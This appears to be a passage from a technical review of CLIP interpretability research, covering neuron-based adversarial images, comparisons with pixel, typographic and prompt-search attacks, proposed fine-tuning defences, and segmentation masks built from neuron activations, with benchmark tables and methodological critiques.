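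They then looked for the cause of each error. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the attention to one group at a time, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. If the groups that caused the largest falls lay outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven. They also counted "fine-grained" errors, in which CLIP relied on the object but confused it with a similar-looking class, such as a chimpanzee with another ape. The table shows results for three of OpenAI's models, on the changed backgrounds and on versions in which they also changed the object's size.

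| Model | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, object also resized | Errors due to background, new background | Errors due to background, object also resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |

With only the background changed, about one in seven of ViT-B/32's errors came from the background, while 37.3% were fine-grained confusions. Resizing the object as well raised background-driven errors from about 7% to about 30% of all images.

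Both findings are relevant to the attack. In the most successful pair, dog → deer, both animals are four-legged mammals, so some of the errors could be fine-grained confusions that an unusual scene makes more likely. A prompt that asks for as many objects as possible will also tend to produce crowded pictures in which the c₁ object is small. The random-neuron baseline partly controls for crowding, since it also uses 25 words. It rarely fooled CLIP, so crowding alone is not enough to fool CLIP reliably. But random neurons may produce words that are harder to draw or less related to any particular setting.

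Written text in the images could also contribute to the misclassifications. The prompt lets the language model convey a place name through something visible, such as a sign with the name on it. If DeepFloyd drew a legible sign, CLIP might respond to the word itself. The paper doesn't report how many of the successful images contain writing.

Generator errors are harder to rule out. A text-to-image model can blend objects, so a ship in a scene full of road vehicles might be drawn with wheels. The researchers removed images by hand for this reason, but they don't explain whether they knew which method had produced each image or whether removed images counted as failures. If removed images did count as failures, the similar-words baseline could be at a disadvantage, because the words closest to v are the most likely to make the generator draw a c₂ object.

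The same difficulty affects other work with generated images. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how much an image's content can change before its label does. The paper excludes generated images with severe artefacts, a changed identity or edits in the wrong place, and concludes that building a fully controlled set of such variations is still a challenge.

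An ablation would distinguish between most of these explanations. One could take the images that fooled CLIP, replace the second-order effects of the 100 chosen neurons with their averages, and check whether the label returns to c₁. If it did, and if doing the same to 100 other neurons from the same layers did not restore the label, the chosen neurons would be responsible for the errors. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report this test.

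### Attacks on pixels and attacks with written words

In most research on adversarial images, an attacker changes pixels, typically by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice and adjusting it until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Soon after CLIP's release, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* described tiny changes to CIFAR-10 images that made CLIP choose the wrong class. The changed images also fooled CLIP when the class had a related description, such as "hound" instead of "dog".

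In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues produced a single pixel pattern that fools many different CLIP encoders, and larger systems built on them, across images and tasks.

These attacks are much more reliable than the neuron-based one, but the faint patterns they add are only changes to pixel values and reveal little about which concepts CLIP confuses. By contrast, someone could accidentally produce a semantic adversarial image by photographing a dog next to certain objects.

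Attacks with written words are closer to the neuron-based attack. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a "finance neuron" in CLIP that responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. The paper also reports that photographs of handwritten text often fool the model, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

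Like Gandelsman and colleagues, they exploited two things that one neuron responds to. But they found the neuron by studying what activates it and wrote the attack by hand, while the later method automatically searches thousands of neurons, starting from what each neuron writes into the embedding. Written words are also far more effective, fooling CLIP about half the time in Jiang and colleagues' test.

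### Searching for misleading scenes by trial and error

Another approach searches for scene descriptions that fool a classifier without examining its neurons. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to fill in a sentence template describing an animal's number, colour, appearance, posture and background, the weather and the viewing angle. The algorithm began with 20 random prompts per animal, generated images from each with Midjourney (a commercial text-to-image model), and combined the words of the prompts that fooled the classifier most often. Each prompt's score also included a small reward for images that CLIP rated as similar to the true class, to keep the animals recognisable.

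After eight rounds, 84.7% of the images fooled a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, averaged over ten animals. Images from prompts with randomly chosen words fooled it 36.5% of the time, and images from prompts that only named the animal fooled it 4.1% of the time. When ten volunteers rated how recognisable the animals were from 1 to 10, images made with the CLIP reward averaged 8.1, and images made without it averaged 3.3.

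The 84.7% isn't directly comparable to the results for CLIP, because Zhu and colleagues attacked a different classifier, counted any wrong label as a success, and used the classifier's outputs to improve the prompts. Their random words also described odd scenes, such as green animals wearing glasses. The high rate for random words shows that an unusual scene can cause misclassification on its own, which is a reason to compare any such attack with random words.

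The search also found patterns that people can interpret. In the most successful prompts, "stretching" filled the posture slot 53.3% of the time, and "foggy" filled the weather slot 46.3% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then searched Google for real photographs of animals in such conditions. The ResNet-101 misclassified 42.0% of them, compared with 14.0% of photographs found with random words. So at least some of the weaknesses weren't created by the image generator.

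Trial-and-error search finds more images that CLIP misclassifies, but the neuron-based attack is more useful for interpretability. A successful search shows that CLIP misclassifies a scene but not why, and it would work equally well if every neuron description were wrong. The neuron-based attack uses the model's internals to predict which objects will cause errors, so its successes, though fewer, are evidence about those internals.

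### CLIP and newer models on generated scenes

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' search to an open-source image generator and tested 22 vision-language models on images of ten kinds of animal. CLIP's accuracy on these images was only 38.25%. SigLIP2, a newer family of Google models that compares images and text much as CLIP does, was the most robust in nearly all tests.

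Jia and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist pixel-level attacks. These models often did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult natural photographs. Their accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Training CLIP to resist altered pixels evidently doesn't protect it against misleading content and can make it more vulnerable.

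Jia and colleagues switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time and found no consistent set of heads behind the errors on generated scenes. For images with misleading text, some heads mattered a great deal, which fits the work by Liu and colleagues on heads that respond to writing. Jia and colleagues concluded that the failures on generated scenes are more diffuse. They did not examine MLP neurons, so these failures could still involve the kind of shared neurons that the second-order method looks for.

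SigLIP2's advantage may not extend to scene context. In Agarwal and colleagues' test with new backgrounds, the SigLIP2 model with 32-pixel patches was more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (54.8% against 47.9%), but the background caused 36.0% of its errors, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's model. The background therefore caused errors on about 16% of all images for SigLIP2 and 7% for OpenAI's model.

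No published study appears to have repeated the neuron-based attack on SigLIP2 or any other newer model. The method should work on other vision transformers that share an embedding space with text, although the neuron directions and word lists would need to be recomputed for each one.

### Fine-tuning as a defence

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that mass-produced adversarial images could harm systems that rely on neural networks. They suggest that defenders could generate such images first and fine-tune CLIP on them, and planned to investigate this. No test of the idea seems to have appeared.

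The nearest published defence, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), has a language model write several descriptions of each class, such as "a furry mammal with four legs that barks" for a dog. The method then alters the pixels of training images to lower their average similarity to these descriptions, and trains CLIP's image encoder to match the altered images to the descriptions again. It varies the descriptions but not the scenes, so it doesn't teach CLIP to ignore an elephant next to a cat.

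Fine-tuning CLIP on generated scenes would be difficult in practice. At success rates of 5 to 8 in 100, collecting 1,000 images that fool CLIP for one pair of classes would take 12,500 to 20,000 generated images, and the researchers checked theirs by hand. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs. Fine-tuning could also teach CLIP to recognise the look of one image generator instead of ignoring the misleading objects. Detecting this would require testing the fine-tuned model on real photographs that combine the same objects.

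## Segmentation masks from neuron activations

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to which object. CLIP's training data has captions but no such labels. Gandelsman and colleagues still produced segmentation masks from CLIP by using the neuron directions to find neurons related to a class, then checking where in the image those neurons are active.

### From a class name to a mask

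The method takes an image and the name of the class to look for:

1. It computes the dot product of the class name's text embedding with the direction of every neuron in layers 8 to 10.
2. It keeps the 200 neurons with the largest absolute values, about 2% of the 9,216 neurons in those layers.
3. It averages these neurons' activations on each patch.
4. It rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1.
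5. It marks every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

The first two steps don't depend on the image, so the same 200 neurons serve every photograph of a dog.

Suppose an image has four patches, the class is "dog", and the method keeps only three neurons:

| | Dog's head | Dog's body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
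| Average | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 |
| In the mask | yes | yes | no | no |

The second-order analysis is used only to choose the neurons. The mask comes from their raw activations, without the later heads' attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the image embedding. A patch that gets little attention therefore counts as much as one that gets a lot. This may be why the neuron heatmaps cover more of an object than heatmaps from Gandelsman and colleagues' earlier decomposition by heads and patches, which tend to highlight a few distinctive parts.

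The absolute value in step 2 causes the same problem as in the attack on pairs of classes. If neuron C pushes images away from "dog" when it is active, its activation on the grass is evidence against a dog there, but the method adds it to the dog's heatmap. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report a version that accounts for the direction of the push.

Rescaling always gives the highest patch a 1, so the method marks something as a dog even in a photograph without one. A single very active patch can also shrink the mask. If neuron A's activation on the head were 10 instead of 4, the head's average would rise to 4.0, the body's rescaled value would fall to 0.42, and the mask would no longer include the body. Several other papers, such as *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), threshold the heatmap at its mean instead. In this example, the mean of the rescaled values is 0.38, so the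 mask would still include the body.

### Measuring the quality of a mask

Researchers usually compare a mask with one drawn by people, using three measures.

**Pixel accuracy** is the percentage of pixels with the right label. It can be misleading when the object is small. If a dog covers 20 of 100 pixels, an empty mask has an accuracy of 80%.

**Mean intersection over union (mIoU)** penalises such a mask more. For one class, *Seg4Diff* (2025) gives the formula:

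IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that the mask correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, which are "object" and "background" in the simplest case. A mask that covers 15 of the dog's 20 pixels and 5 background pixels has an IoU of 15 / 25 = 60% for the dog and 75 / 85 ≈ 88% for the background, so its mIoU is about 74%. The empty mask has an IoU of 0% for the dog and 80% for the background, so its mIoU is 40%.

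**Mean average precision (mAP)** evaluates the heatmap before the cut is applied. Precision is the percentage of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the percentage of the object's pixels that are marked. Lowering the cut raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) defines it, and mAP averages it over images or classes. Average precision depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so the higher activation on the dog's head in the example would shrink the mask without changing the average precision.

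### Results on ImageNet-Segmentation

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the masks on ImageNet-Segmentation, a dataset in which people have marked the object in 4,276 ImageNet validation images from 445 categories. The table shows the masks' scores in percent. "Raw attention" uses the class token's attention weights as the heatmap, and Chefer and colleagues' method traces relevance backwards through the network.

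| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Decomposition by heads and patches | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neuron masks | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

The neuron masks score 9.2 points of mIoU higher than raw attention but only 0.9 higher than the earlier decomposition. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how the scores vary with the number of neurons, the choice of layers or the threshold, so the earlier decomposition could come out ahead under different settings.

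Scores for the same method also differ a lot between papers. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) tested seven CLIP-based methods on this benchmark. The table compares its mIoU scores with those of Gandelsman and colleagues.

| Method | Gandelsman and colleagues | Helbling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-LRP | 35.5 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 42.6 | 55.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 49.1 | 61.95 |
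| Raw attention | 49.8 | 46.37 |
| Decomposition by heads and patches | 58.1 | 54.50 |
| Neuron masks | 59.0 | not tested |

Partial-LRP scores more than 22 points higher in one paper than in the other, perhaps because the researchers used different CLIP models or settings. With Helbling and colleagues' numbers, Chefer and colleagues' method would beat the neuron masks on all three measures. The neuron masks are therefore competitive with other CLIP-based methods, but a 0.9-point lead doesn't establish that they are the best.

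The benchmark is also a weak test of whether the neurons correspond to the class. Each image has one main object, so a method can score well by finding the most prominent object without identifying it. Helbling and colleagues found that the attention maps of DINO, a vision transformer trained without any text, reached an mIoU of 69.44%, higher than every CLIP-based method in either table. Building masks from 200 random neurons, or from the 200 neurons for a wrong class name, would show how much the neuron directions contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report either control for segmentation, although they used random neurons as a baseline for their adversarial images.

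### Several classes in one image

Telling classes apart matters more when an image contains several of them. Bu and Gandelsman tested this with RN50x16, a CLIP ResNet, on PASCAL Context, which has about 5,000 images according to *DCP-CLIP* (2026). A common version of the dataset has 59 classes.

Their method uses neuron-head pairs, each of which is one neuron's contribution through one attention head. For each class, they select the k pairs whose directions are most similar to the class name. They then multiply two maps for each pair:

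- The neuron map shows the neuron's activation at each location.
- The head map shows how well the information that the head copies from each location matches the class name.

At each location, a class's score is the sum of these products over all k pairs, and the location gets the label of the highest-scoring class.

Suppose the class is "dog" and the image has three locations, showing a dog, a cat and a wall. If the neuron map is (2, 2, 0) and the head map is (0.3, 0, 0.2), their elementwise product is (0.6, 0, 0). The neuron map alone would mark both animals, and the head map alone would give the wall a fairly high score.

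| Method | Model | mIoU on PASCAL Context |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | RN50x16 | 16.5% |
| Self-self attention | RN50x16 | 22.2% |
| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8% |
| Head maps only | RN50x16 | 24.7% |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | RN50x16 | 26.2% |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1% |

MaskCLIP compares each location's own features with the class names, without the last layer's usual mixing between locations. In self-self attention, locations with similar features exchange information. Bu and Gandelsman ran both methods in the same setup as their own, but took SC-CLIP's score from its paper. Their 3.4-point gain over MaskCLIP is therefore more trustworthy than their comparison with SC-CLIP.

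Most of the performance comes from the head maps. Adding the neuron maps raises the mIoU by only 1.5 points, and the neuron maps alone do worse than MaskCLIP. The result for the neuron maps alone is the closest available evidence of how masks made only from neuron activations perform on several classes, since Gandelsman and colleagues tested theirs only on single objects. The transformer's neurons could do better, because the two methods use different models and select neurons differently.

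### What 20,000 pairs per class imply

Bu and Gandelsman got 26.2% with k = 20,000 pairs per class and 20.0% with k = 100. This is awkward for interpretability, because ideally a few pairs would represent "dog" and could be used to locate dogs. The model has about 147,000 pairs, so the better setting uses about 14% of them for each class. With 59 classes, the average pair would be used for about eight.

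The researchers also found that as k grows, the similarity between the pairs and the class name drops sharply and the heatmaps become noisier. A larger k worked better, although they had expected a small one to. With 20,000 pairs, each of the 48 heads has over 400 selected neurons on average, so the neuron maps may mostly show where the model is generally active. A person couldn't inspect so many pairs, and most of them have little to do with the class name.

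However, the result doesn't prove that the top 100 pairs fail to represent the class. Each location gets the label of the class with the highest score, so the classes' scores must be on comparable scales. Suppose the top pairs for "grass" have activations ten times as high as those for "dog". The dog's location could then get the label "grass" even if the heatmap for "dog" is correct. Bu and Gandelsman observed that the maps' ranges become more similar as k grows, which could explain part of the improvement.

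This scaling problem can be large. In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) evaluated DAAM, which makes heatmaps from the attention between words and image locations in a text-to-image model. On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, DAAM had an mAP of 75.7% but an mIoU of 5.9%. Each class's heatmap ranked the pixels well, but the researchers found that the values were not comparable across classes.

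Bu and Gandelsman suggest that better ways of setting thresholds could help. Rescaling each class's map before comparing the maps at k = 100 would show whether the small set fails because of its scale or because it lacks information about the class.

### Removing attention artefacts

Patch tokens with long vectors also affect segmentation because they draw the class token's attention to the background. Jiang and colleagues used the register neurons to move the long vectors to an extra input token, a method that needs no training.

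They then made masks from the class token's attention in the last layer, averaged over its heads, and tested them on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Model | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP with the extra token | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 with the extra token | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 trained with registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |

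The extra token raised OpenCLIP's mIoU by 5.3 points and its mAP by 2.9, but lowered its pixel accuracy by 1.8. DINOv2's scores hardly changed. The version of DINOv2 trained with registers had the highest pixel accuracy and the lowest mIoU, so cleaner attention maps don't consistently produce better masks.

These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. If a mask labels 87.6% of pixels correctly, its average IoU over object and background can't be below 43.8%, the value for an empty mask with that accuracy. DINOv2's 38.3% is lower, so Jiang and colleagues must have computed at least one of the measures differently, perhaps by counting only the object's IoU. Comparing the rows with each other is still informative.

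The experiment improved attention maps. Neuron masks don't use attention weights, so they may gain less. The only test of neuron-based segmentation is on the ResNet model, where Bu and Gandelsman adjusted the register neurons. This raised mIoU by 0.36% with 100 pairs, but with more pairs the gain was negligible or mIoU fell.

### Newer methods that need no training

By 2025, the best training-free results on ImageNet-Segmentation came from image generators instead of CLIP. Helbling and colleagues' ConceptAttention uses Flux, a transformer that generates images from text. The method passes extra tokens for concepts such as "dog", "grass" and "sky" through Flux along with a real photograph, with noise added at step 500 of 1,000. The concept tokens receive information from the image patches and from one another but send none to the patches, so they don't change how the model processes the photograph.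 ConceptAttention computes each concept's heatmap by taking the dot products between the concept's attention output and those of the patches, then averaging over the last 10 of 18 layers.

ConceptAttention reached a pixel accuracy of 83.07%, an mIoU of 71.04% and an mAP of 90.45%, compared with 78.1%, 59.0% and 84.9% for the neuron masks. Part of its lead comes from a softmax that divides each patch's score among the target class and several background concepts. Without the softmax, its mIoU was 64.95%. The neuron method doesn't use background concepts, so adding some might improve it too.

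CLIP-based methods have improved less on this benchmark. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports scores of 78.79%, 60.22% and 84.86%, nearly the same as those of the neuron masks. *RefAM* (2025) claims to beat ConceptAttention, but points out that ConceptAttention was originally meant to interpret a model, not to be a practical segmentation tool. The same is true of the neuron masks, which are useful for checking what the neurons respond to even if another method segments images more accurately.

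On PASCAL Context, the better methods that use CLIP's vision transformers score well above those that use its ResNets, and image generators score highest. The table combines results from several papers.

| Method | Model | mIoU | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-head pairs | CLIP RN50x16 | 26.2% | Bu and Gandelsman |
| MaskCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.4% | *TraceCLIP* |
| TraceCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | *TraceCLIP* |
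| SC-CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.1% | Bu and Gandelsman |
| Decomposition by heads and patches | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 42.1% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 44.6% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3 | 48.4% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Seg4Diff refined with MaViSeg | Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.8% | Chakraborty and colleagues |

Only scores from the same paper are directly comparable. For example, *TraceCLIP* reads out the last layer's patch contributions in much the same way as the decomposition by heads and patches, and gets 22.9% on ViT-B/16. Chakraborty and colleagues got 42.1% with that decomposition, but the difference probably reflects their larger model and different test procedure as well as the decomposition's use of more layers. Methods that use image generators don't always score higher. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, the decomposition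 got 32.4% on ADE20K (varied scenes with 150 classes) and 23.5% on Cityscapes (street scenes), while ConceptAttention got 22.2% and 19.0%.

Much of the recent progress comes from letting similar patches share information. In *TraceCLIP*'s tests on five benchmarks, comparing each patch's last-layer value vector with the class names gave an average mIoU of 26.3%. Averaging these vectors over similar patches raised it to 37.5%, and discouraging averaging across likely object boundaries raised it further, to 39.8%. MaViSeg also spreads scores between similar patches, so a patch in the middle of a dog can get its label from patches that clearly show a dog.

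MaViSeg needs only a score for each patch-concept pair and a feature vector for each patch. Neuron activation maps could provide the scores and CLIP's patch tokens could provide the vectors, but no published study appears to have tried this combination.
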